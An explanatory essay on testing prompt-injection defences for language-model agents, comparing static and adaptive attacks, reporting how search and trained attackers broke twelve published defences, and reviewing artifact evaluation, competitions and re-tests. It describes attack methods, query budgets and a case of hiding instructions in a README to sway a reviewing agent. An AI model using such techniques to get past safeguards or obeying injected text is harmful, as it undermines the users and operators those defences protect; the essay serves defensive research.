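A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures for Mistral-7B as the attack's success rate. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three and argue that the last column is the most useful for defenders. However, part of the difference between the last two columns may come from trying each request 36 times instead of once. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much varying the settings adds.

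These choices matter most when a team compares a system with and without its defence. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter and 32 of 100 succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference is roughly −5 to +21 points, so the filter might have no effect, and this interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. The comparison is more informative if the team runs both versions on the same requests, with the same judge and number of tries, and repeats the whole test with several seeds. If the team also publishes the result of every run, others can see how often the defence failed and how badly.

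## Tests by attackers who know the defence

A test whose attacks take no account of the defence can mislead, even if its code is correct and it has been run repeatedly. Suppose a filter stops 95% of all the ways to word a certain injected instruction. A static test with randomly chosen wordings will correctly measure an attack success rate of 5% or less. But an attacker with a copy of the filter needs only about 20 attempts on average to find a wording that passes, and can then send it to thousands of people, almost none of whom the filter will protect.

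A fixed list of attacks also works less well against a new target. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved 62 series of messages, each of which an AI attacker had used to break one of three leading models, and replayed each series against all three. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original target and 11.8% of the time against the other two. Public collections consist largely of attacks that worked on earlier systems, so a low success rate may show only that the attacks were suited to a different target.

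### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first learned this from adversarial examples. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting such inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke more defences in 2018, as did Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. Both groups often used variants of simple attacks that were already known, and leading conferences had accepted some of the defences they broke. Carlini broke another defence, SABRE, in 2024.

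Adaptive tests of image defences were fairly easy to run. A researcher could write a short program for the defence that followed the gradient to a successful attack. This works badly with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short string. According to Nasr and colleagues, skilled people still routinely outperform such programs. They think developers fell back on fixed lists and ready-made algorithms because they had no strong attack that was easy to run, and that adaptive testing of language-model defences is now worse as a result than adaptive testing of image defences was ten years ago.

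### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues released their study as a preprint in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, accepted it for 2026. They chose 12 well-known defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Because the sample isn't random, the results don't show what share of all published defences would fail.

- **Added instructions.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers.
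- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Separate detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injected instruction.

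The near-zero attack success rates in the original papers included 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplace, travel and banking tasks for testing agents. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including those they described as adaptive.

For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to succeed. Most of the automated attacks were of two types. In one, a language model proposed attacks and was trained further on how the defended system responded. In the other, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

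The team wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources needed, so it assumed that attackers know the design and have plenty of computing power. The attacker that received further training had the methods section of each defence's paper and made 32 series of five attempts at each task. It started from an unreleased model with no safety training, which few real attackers could obtain. The rewriting attack, which the paper calls a search attack, had at most 800 queries per task and could also see the confidence of any detector it attacked. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes find ways to score well without achieving their goal.

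The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
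| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every static attack on the Gemini agent, but the search attack succeeded against both on most tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. A team that tested any of these defences only with static attacks on GPT-5 Mini could have reported perfect protection that came entirely from the model.

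The paper's headline attack success rate of over 90% for most defences doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where the highest rate was 81%. The 81% figure leaves out some tasks, which may explain why it is higher than the 75% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would also produce high rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. PIGuard held up best on the Gemini agent, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by about half.

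The other five defences did no better. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Attacks also succeeded every time against StruQ, though the attacker only had to get a fixed phrase into the answer. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model carry out a different task from the one it had been set, and the model did so with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

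The tests of MELON also show how much knowing the design helps an attacker. On an agent based on Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge. Most of its success therefore came from repeated attempts with feedback, which a developer can't prevent by keeping the design secret.

The researchers could compare the search attack with the human contestants in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted a scenario and the search attack ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

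*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found the same pattern at lower rates, using different attacks. On a small open model, static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

### Two re-tests of defences for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents based on two small open models, seven months before the work by Nasr's team. The defences included detectors, warnings in the instructions, paraphrasing of untrusted text, and further training. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases every time. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but no more than 10% of the adapted ones.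 It appears to be the Protect AI detector that Nasr's team later broke as well.

On one of the two agents, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence. The adapted attacks succeeded far more often against a defended agent than the original attacks did against an undefended one, which mainly shows how strong the adapted attacks were. To test whether the defences helped at all, the team would have had to run equally strong attacks on the undefended agent.

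In November 2025, Ji and colleagues re-tested published defences under a single configuration, because earlier evaluations had used different models and settings. All the defences ran on GPT-4o except SecAlign, a trained version of a Llama model. Across three static collections, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time against GPT-4o alone and between 0% and 9.1% of the time against the defended versions. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. Attacks against it succeeded 0% of the time with rules people had written for the test and 4.6% of the time with rules written by a language model.

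The team then studied the failures and designed new attacks against particular defences. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, with retained usefulness calculated from the team's figures.

| Defence | Static attacks | Attacks designed for the defence | Retained usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 0.48% | 1.91% | 46% |
| Tool Filter | 1.05% | 3.06% | 87% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 1.90% | 74% |
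| LlamaFirewall | 0.84% | 3.37% | 96% |
| Task Shield | 2.07% | 5.37% | 104% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 4.53% | 90% |

Ji and colleagues present these two- to almost fivefold increases as evidence of severe flaws, but the new rates are still low. For the first four defences, a language model judged the new attacks, while the benchmark's own rules had apparently scored the static ones, so some of the increase could come from the change in scoring.

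MELON's results are the most useful because several teams tested it. Static attacks succeeded against it 1% of the time, the attacks designed by Ji and colleagues 5%, and the search attack used by Nasr and colleagues 71–95%. The tests used different models, but the main reason for the gap is probably how much effort went into each attack. Ji and colleagues wrote one pattern for each defence and adjusted it only slightly, while the search attack could revise each attempt hundreds of times. Calling an attack "adaptive" therefore gives little information about its strength unless the paper also reports how many attempts the attacker had and what it could see after each one.

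### Attackers that learn from each refusal

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback directly, in a benchmark for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The benchmark contains 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or assessing a paper whose authors have planted a forged review score. An AI attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees every response, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the last. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests.

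| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These are the revised figures; Jain and colleagues still give 8.3–19.0% in the conference listing. The rates were still rising at round 15, so they would probably have been higher in a longer contest.

An attacker with 15 attempts would be expected to succeed more often even if it learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, the team ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the responses to them. It succeeded in none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 for an attacker that could see them, so learning mattered much more than repetition, at least in these scenarios.

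Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, attackers obtained the password from Claude in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 3 of 60. The forged review score worked on Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and on Claude in none. A defence tested on only one of these scenarios could look excellent or useless depending on the model.

### Do real attackers have such resources?

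Ji and colleagues object that real attackers have little computing power and knowledge, and this is a fair objection to some of these tests. For example, Zhan and colleagues used full access to the internals of two small models. Nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model has that kind of access to it.

The search attack is much harder to dismiss. Across all the models and defences, its median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, excluding tasks on which it never succeeded. A person with an ordinary paid account could afford that many.

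Lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle for attackers than cost. Someone who hides an instruction in an email usually can't see how the recipient's assistant responds, and the attackers without feedback in the ICML benchmark never succeeded. But an attacker who can obtain the same model and defence can practise in private and send only what worked. The replay experiment suggests this would often succeed, since about two thirds of the replays against the original target did. A company may gain some protection by keeping its exact set-up private, but the developers of a defence with public code can't count on that.

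### When a broken defence still helps

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results also give some evidence that defences make attacks harder. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. On the Gemini agent, the median number of queries rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard.

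In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini. With Spotlighting, the share went up on four of the six models. These shares are only a rough measure of difficulty, because the contest rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked.

PIGuard's users would lose about half of the agent's usefulness to make an attacker send 33 extra queries, which would hardly delay an automated attack. Jain and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, a single paragraph telling the model to prefer the original task when later text contradicts it. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, but made no difference in the password scenario. Developers can reasonably recommend a measure like this if they claim only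 a reduction of that size for attacks of that kind.

### Defences that rely on design

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, because the attacks were bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. The failure of all 12 defences they tested is therefore no evidence against the excluded type. The researchers add that defences of this type suit a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

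Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, and static attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on average. Most of the successes came from a collection in which the attacker's tools closely resemble legitimate ones. The team also found a case in which untrusted text reached the model that writes the plan, which the design should make impossible. CaMeL's repository has a disclaimer about this kind of fault. However, the team had switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, so it didn't test the complete defence.

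In June 2026, it was still unknown whether defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model would survive a strong adaptive attack, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper sets out a test for CaMeL, Progent and similar systems in which the attacker knows the rules. It also asks testers to measure how much less useful the defence makes the agent and how often the system asks the user for approval, because frequent requests may train people to click "yes".

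One simple defence of this type has held up in a long test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations by an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that checks each response before the user receives it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacks built on one another, the rule of three can't be used to estimate the true leak rate; for independent attacks, it would give an upper limit of 0.02%. The filter also checks only responses, so it can keep a password out of an answer but can't stop an agent from deleting a file.

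### New defences and stronger attackers in 2026

Some developers now test their own defences adaptively. *MINE* (2026), a method for removing injected text from documents, includes a test against an attacker who knows the algorithm and all its settings. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 23.20% on another. This result is much more informative than a static score, but the attack had one fixed design, and the defence's own developers, who created it, had little reason to look for a stronger one.

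*RAISED* (2026), a training method for agents, claims protection only against static attacks. Its developers tried a published adaptive attack, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They left these runs out of their results, rather than report a 0% attack success rate as many teams would have, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

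Newer models have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But an attack carried over to a new model is static again, because it has not been adapted to that model. The team, from Google DeepMind, therefore built a new attacker from a group of AI agents that share notes as they search. It reliably got models to follow injected instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable.

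These results apply more to the models than to the products built on them, because the team switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use. The attackers' goals were also harmless, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutor, and a model that carries out such a task might still refuse to send someone's files to a stranger.

Developers who want to run such a test will find few tools for it, because most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one that was public and reproducible, and it had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models.

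## How independent replication is organised

Strong attack tools are scarce, so the developers of a defence often depend on others for a serious test. These may be conference reviewers, rival researchers, contestants or government staff. What they check depends largely on who starts the process and who pays for it.

### Artifact evaluation at USENIX Security

In artifact evaluation, researchers submit the code and data behind a paper to a conference committee, which examines them. The committee members are volunteers, so the process mainly requires their time and the researchers' preparation. The practice reached computer science in 2011 at a software-engineering conference, and in 2020 USENIX Security became the first leading security conference to adopt it, according to *SoK*, a review of reproducibility and replication in security research by Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues (2025).

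USENIX Security has made the first part of the process compulsory under the 2026 rules in its call for artifacts.

1. Authors submit the paper with an anonymous link to their artifacts and a list of what they will publish. If they can't share something, they have to explain why, and the reviewers can reject the explanation.
2. After conditional acceptance, most authors have a week to place the artifacts in a permanent repository such as Zenodo. GitHub and personal websites don't count.
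3. The committee checks that the promised files are there, that they match the original submission, and that they cover the paper's main contributions. If they don't, the conference withdraws its acceptance.
4. Once the final papers are in, authors may apply for further badges. At least two committee members review each artifact and can ask the authors to fix problems.

USENIX Security's *Badges* page for 2025 defines three badges. "Artifacts Available" requires only that the files are public and permanent, whether or not the code works. "Artifacts Functional" requires documentation, all the key components described in the paper, and software that runs. "Results Reproduced" requires the committee to obtain the paper's main results from the artifacts, within an allowed tolerance.

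A repository with an empty function in place of its detector could therefore earn the first badge, but a careful reviewer should refuse it the second. A repository that hard-codes the success rate in its results table should not earn the third. The site secartifacts publishes material for these committees, and the reviewers' checklist in its *Tips* calls for documented scripts that researchers can match to the paper's claims, because "merely producing the right output is not enough".

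For the two optional badges, authors also write an appendix of about three pages that lists the paper's major claims and explains how to reproduce each one. They are expected to improve the code during the discussion with reviewers, which lasts about four weeks. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* recommend that these authors give the concept DOI, so that the link in the paper leads to the latest version of the code. That version may differ from the one that existed when the paper was final.

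The rules also allow authors to keep dangerous files in a restricted Zenodo record, publish the rest, and still apply for the functional and reproduced badges. The false answers that Russinovich withheld could go in such a record.

The results secartifacts lists for the security conference NDSS, and the corresponding lists for IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, show how far artifacts get in evaluation. The USENIX figures count the papers listed in June 2026, before the decisions for the second of the year's two submission cycles.

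| Conference in 2026 | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| USENIX Security, first cycle | about 150 | 51 | 44 |

At USENIX Security, only about 30% of the listed papers had the reproduced badge. *Lethe*, which proposes a way to remove hidden backdoors from language models, was one of the papers without it. The lists don't show who applied for which badge, so a missing badge may mean that nobody applied for it.

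### What a "reproduced" badge leaves untested

The committee uses the authors' code and attacks to decide whether to award the reproduced badge. If those attacks are weak, the committee will get the same inflated result, so this check would probably have missed the bug in SABRE's test. The badge doesn't require the volunteers to design a new attack for every defence, and they couldn't be expected to do so in four weeks.

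The ACM scheme has a separate badge for results that another team obtains without the authors' artifacts. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, points out that ordinary artifact evaluation can't lead to this badge, because the committee works with the files the authors supply.

To describe a second team's work more precisely, Olszewski and colleagues divide an experiment into five parts: the problem, the domain (its setting), the method, the data and the analysis. The second team can keep or change each part, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Olszewski and colleagues draw these as a branching diagram called the Tree of Validity. Artifact evaluation covers only the combination in which all five parts stay the same.

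For security research, they add the threat model to the tree, including what the attacker knows and what the defender can do. For the invented email filter with a 5% attack success rate, the scheme separates four tests that a reader might otherwise all call "replication".

| What the second team changes | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the code gives the reported 5% |
| The method: it rebuilds the filter from the paper | Whether the description is complete enough to give a similar rate |
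| The data: it collects harmless emails from another company | Whether the false positive rate stays at 4% |
| The threat model: the attacker has read the filter's code | How often adaptive attacks succeed |

The tree also shows which tests can't be run from an incomplete release. Entangled Watermarks is a defence that trains secret input–output pairs into a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Its developers tested it against four adaptive attackers. The public code trains the protected models but doesn't include the experiments in which an attacker tries to remove the watermark by further training. Another team would have to rebuild those experiments, which matter most for judging the defence.

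Even complete artifacts may not allow an exact repeat. Olszewski and colleagues reran the data collection of a 2022 prize-winning artifact that looks for privacy violations in website cookies. By January 2025, 1,032 of its 6,940 web addresses (14.9%) no longer worked, and the rerun found only 42% as many advertising cookies as the original. Tests of defences for language models are similarly hard to repeat when a provider withdraws the model used.

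The scheme makes it much easier to say what was repeated, but it doesn't specify how close a second result has to be to the first. Earlier studies have used thresholds such as 10%, which the team considers arbitrary. If a defence has a reported attack success rate of 2% and a second test finds 4%, the difference is only two percentage points, but twice as many attacks succeed.

### Badged code can stop working or be unsafe

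A badge records that the artifact worked for the committee at the time. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artifacts that had earned one of the highest badges at two security conferences, some of them in 2020. They worked without the authors' help and generally stopped after an hour per artifact. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, reports the outcome:

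- About 12% of the artifacts were missing or lacked essential components, which left 85.
- Another 23 needed hardware or software beyond what the study assumed to be widely available.
- Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour, and 23 of these took less than ten minutes of active work.

Three artifacts had become unusable four months after evaluation. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", which other researchers would keep up to date while the published version is preserved. This would help anyone who wants to attack an older defence, but a success rate measured on the original wouldn't automatically apply to the updated versions.

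Artifact committees don't check whether the code is safe to install, either. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) ran automatic scanners on 1,388 artifacts from four leading security conferences and got 132,431 warnings of possible security problems. Many such warnings are harmless in context, but the researchers judged 44.8% of those they reviewed to be relevant to security. That figure is a share of warnings, not of artifacts, and a single repository can produce hundreds of warnings.

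One of their examples is a tool that builds system commands from an address the user supplies. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the researcher types the address. If a company put the same code behind a public website, a stranger could use the address field to run commands on the company's computer. A company that installs a defence straight from a research repository could therefore block one kind of attack and expose itself to another, even if the defence has all three badges.

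### Who writes re-evaluation papers

A re-evaluation starts when another team chooses a defence to attack. The team needs no permission, because it can work from the public paper, code and models. Its employers or research grants usually fund the work.

The paper by Nasr and colleagues shows what kind of team can test defences on a large scale. Nine of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the others came from two universities and two smaller organisations, LearnPrompting and AI Sequrity Company. Such a team has the skill and computing power for strong attacks, but it isn't entirely neutral. One of the 12 defences it broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. That result is more credible because it went against an author's employer, but readers should look for such connections when a company's researchers report that a rival's defence fails.

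There is no general rule for how attackers should contact developers. Carlini published his findings on SABRE without the final code, while Qi and colleagues tested a newer version of TAR at its developers' request. Early contact is useful because it can reveal that the public code is incomplete or that the attackers have misread the threat model. A deadline is also useful, because without one developers could keep postponing a bad result by promising another version.

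Researchers who replicate defences independently are credited mostly through publications. Breaking 12 well-known defences led to a paper at a major conference, but breaking a defence from one obscure preprint probably wouldn't. A team that attacks a defence for weeks and fails has even less to publish. Failed attacks are therefore probably underreported, and most defences have no re-evaluation.

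The USENIX rules could slightly ease the shortage of attack tools, because a paper with a new attack also has to come with its artifacts or a justification for withholding them. The rules accept ethical concerns as a possible justification, so some attackers will still keep their best tools private.

### Shared test platforms

Developers can test a defence on a shared platform without waiting for others to take an interest in it. Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024 as open-source software with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. A developer adds the defence to the program that runs the agent, then measures how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Nobody has to approve the defence, and the developer pays for the model calls. PIArena, a platform for testing prompt injection, followed in April 2026.

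The drawback of this convenience is that the developer also chooses the model, the settings and the attacks. AgentDojo lets users write new attacks, but a developer who runs only the supplied ones is running a static test. Nasr's team used AgentDojo to show how misleading static tests can be.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences for image classifiers, gives developers less freedom. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set it up to test all entries with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Developers apply through GitHub with their paper, code and trained model. The ranking includes only models that AutoAttack can test fairly. For example, a model's output must not vary randomly, and its gradients should generally not be zero, so a defence that rounds pixel values wouldn't qualify. If someone finds a stronger attack on a ranked model, the maintainers can lower its score,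 which partly makes up for using the same attacks on every defence.

Platforms for testing agent defences are less developed. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 22 studies with public artifacts and 11 benchmarks. They found few adaptive tests of defences, and the measures of success were hard to compare. Most of the evidence came from single agents, so there may be no suitable platform for testing a defence designed for several cooperating agents.

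### A competition with 839 entrants

Competition organisers choose the defences and pay outsiders to attack them. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with academic partners from December 2024, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message of their choosing. Several defences protected the assistant, including Spotlighting and a language model acting as a judge. Contestants learned how far each attack got, including whether it passed the defence and whether the assistant called the email tool.

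The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks, an average of 248 each, for a prize fund of $10,000. The prize money came to about five cents per attack, excluding the cost of the models and the organisers' work. Few research teams could produce such a variety of human attacks at that price.

The number may not reflect how strong a defence is. Contestants tend to concentrate on whatever earns points, so a defence that nobody broke may have attracted little effort. The organisers also published the attacks as a dataset. It is valuable for research, but it tests later defences only against fixed attacks that were not designed for them.

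Companies also offer bounties, which are payments for each valid attack on their own systems. A bounty can stay open for years, but if the company doesn't publish the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of successful attacks means that the defence is strong or that few people tried.

### Government institutes and audits

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded bodies that test AI systems. They concentrate on models from leading developers, and their tests include checks for dangerous capabilities and for whether attackers can get past the built-in safeguards. Developers sometimes give them access that other researchers don't have. The institutes rarely test a defence just because someone has published a paper about it.

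Government institutes can help other testers by publishing their methods. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the institute's new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. In a further test, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute published its improvements to AgentDojo for other teams to use. The UK institute has also released Inspect, a free program for running tests on language models.

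Audits usually check whether a company follows a law, a standard or its own commitments. An auditor might confirm that a company has installed the filter it promised and keeps proper records, without trying to get past the filter. The audits required by Illinois SB 315 don't begin until 2028, so they can't yet provide evidence about any defence.

### Language models as artifact reviewers

Committees have limited time, so Heye and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of the committees' work. In their toolkit, a small model first estimates from the paper and README whether the results look reproducible. An agent then tries to install and run the code, and a third step checks the paper's methods for common flaws.

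The first two steps can be compared with a trivial rule that labels every paper "does not run". The last column is calculated from the team's tables.

| Step | Papers | Accuracy | Accuracy of the trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper and README | 130 | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Installing and running the code | 311 | 66.2% | 73.6% |
| Both steps combined | 126 | 72.2% | 73.8% |

The toolkit's headline accuracy of over 72% is therefore slightly lower than that of the trivial rule, which involves no testing, so it is a poor reason to trust the toolkit's assessments. The trivial rule is still useless in practice because it never finds a working artifact, whereas the agent sometimes delivers one that is ready to use.

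The first step was designed to avoid discarding working code, and it kept 53 of 56 runnable artifacts. It did so by discarding only six papers in total, three of which had code that ran. In the combined test, the toolkit missed 24 of the 33 artifacts that ran with the README's instructions alone. Those 24 are 19% of all the papers in the test, although the study's text gives this error as about 7%.

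The third step did better, recognising seven common flaws with at least 90% accuracy. However, the dataset contained only 30 papers, and ten of them were used to set up the method. With 20 or fewer left for testing, a single error changes the accuracy by at least five percentage points. Two other flaws couldn't be tested because there were too few examples. One was data snooping, in which information from the test set influences a system's development. For example, the developers of a defence might write the filter's rules after looking at the test attacks.

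The models in the study were small and old, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Authors could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a README to influence the reviewing agent. Heye and colleagues expect an isolated environment and a human check to keep the damage negligible. Even when the authors are honest, defence repositories often contain hundreds of prompt injections as test data, which the agent may read.

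Better models would speed up the search for missing files and broken code. To learn whether a defence resists attack, a committee would need an agent that attacks it, like those in *AutoAdvExBench*, and a human to confirm any successful attacks.

### The path of a lone author's preprint

Suppose one person has published a prompt-injection filter for email assistants on Zenodo. The design is complete, but part of the code is a placeholder and nobody has measured the filter's performance.

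| Route | Is it open to this preprint? | Main cost to the author |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant that checks the code | Yes | A small fee and time to verify its answers |
| AgentDojo | Yes, once the code works | Programming and model calls |
| RobustBench | No, it covers image classifiers | None |
| Artifact evaluation | Only after a conference accepts the paper | Months of experiments and writing |
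| Re-evaluation paper | Yes, if another team chooses it | Nothing, but the author can't make it happen |
| Competition run by others | Only if the organisers include it | Help with installation |
| The author's own bounty | Yes | Prizes and running costs |
| Public institute | Very unlikely | None |

The author first has to replace the placeholder with working code, because every test depends on it. An AI assistant can help find the parts of the code that don't do what the paper describes.

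AgentDojo can then provide the first measurement. If each of the 629 security cases takes ten model calls, running them with and without the filter takes 12,580 calls, which would cost about $126 at an assumed price of one cent per call. Testing several models or repeating the runs would multiply the cost, but someone without a grant could probably still afford it. This would be a static test run by the defence's own author, which is still better than no test.

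Artifact evaluation comes much later than an early preprint. USENIX Security takes artifacts only for papers it has already accepted, and reviewers are unlikely to accept a defence without results. In the second cycle of 2026, authors received decisions on their papers on 14 May and on the reproduced badge on 29 July, about eleven weeks later.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes a system that would let the wider research community examine and reproduce results after publication. If it accepted preprints, the system could suit lone authors well, because they would not need to have a paper accepted at a conference first. It would still depend on volunteers choosing to look at an unknown person's code.

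In the meantime, the author can approach a colleague or offer a small bounty. A useful offer specifies the version of the filter, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the number of attempts allowed. It should also pay something for a complete log, even if every attack fails. If it paid only for success, the author would never learn whether the filter had withstood 300 attempts or none. A capable student might spend a day attacking the filter for $200. That is far less than Nasr's team invested, but the student could find a wording that gets through before anyone relies on the filter. The author can then add the log to the Zenodo record, including the successful attacks if they are safe to publish, so the next tester can build on it.

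## Should an untested defence be published?

The author of the email filter could also have kept it private until somebody tested it. Researchers have argued for years about whether to post work early, and the question matters more for defences because people may rely on them for protection. Nobody in this dispute defends inventing results, but they disagree about whether authors should publish a design, with or without code, while admitting that they don't know how well it works.

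### The case for publishing first

The argument for early publication has four premises, given here with the state of the evidence for each.

1. Ideas improve through early criticism. (Evidence: individual cases, and a small count that gives little support.)
2. Testing costs more than many authors can pay. (Evidence: rough prices, but no survey of authors.)
3. A public date settles who had an idea first. (Evidence: individual cases, some of them unfavourable.)
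4. A plan published before the results guards against selective reporting. (Evidence: some from economics, none for defences.)

If all four are true, authors should be free to publish a defence as soon as they can describe it.

In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun proposes separating publication from evaluation. Authors would post a paper when they thought it was ready, and groups of reviewers would choose which papers to assess and publish their reviews alongside them. His main example is SIFT, David Lowe's method for recognising objects in images. Two computer-vision conferences rejected early versions around 1997, and one of them accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. The 2004 journal version became the most cited paper in the engineering sciences in 2005. LeCun says the delay held back computer vision by several years.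 But he also says researchers accepted SIFT only after Lowe had demonstrated it in a working system, so the example is better evidence for publishing good results quickly than for publishing ideas without results.

One objection is that most preprints attract no criticism. Of the papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2013 and 2014, 22 had appeared on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions. Apart from corrections in the first two weeks, 18 of these were not updated before acceptance, and only two of the other four had updates that looked like possible responses to readers. The sample is small and old, and authors may have saved their improvements for the final version, but it gives little sign of a lively exchange. Even so, an unpublished defence can't receive any outside criticism. Carlini could find the bug in SABRE's test because the code was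 public. His criticism didn't lead to a version that withstood his attacks, but it warned others about the defence.

An author with working code can usually afford some test before publishing, since running AgentDojo's static test cases would cost roughly $126 by the estimate given earlier. Testing may not take long either. kylrth's blog post *Troubling trends in machine learning scholarship* summarises an essay on careless research papers, and the essay's authors expect their standards to add only a few days' work. But the affordable tests are also the least informative, and few authors can hire someone with the skills to mount a strong adaptive attack. The essay's authors would also rather see someone break their standards than leave a useful idea unsaid. That seems a sensible exception for an author who has run the affordable test and can't get the stronger one. Nobody appears to have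 asked people who published untested defences whether they were in that position.

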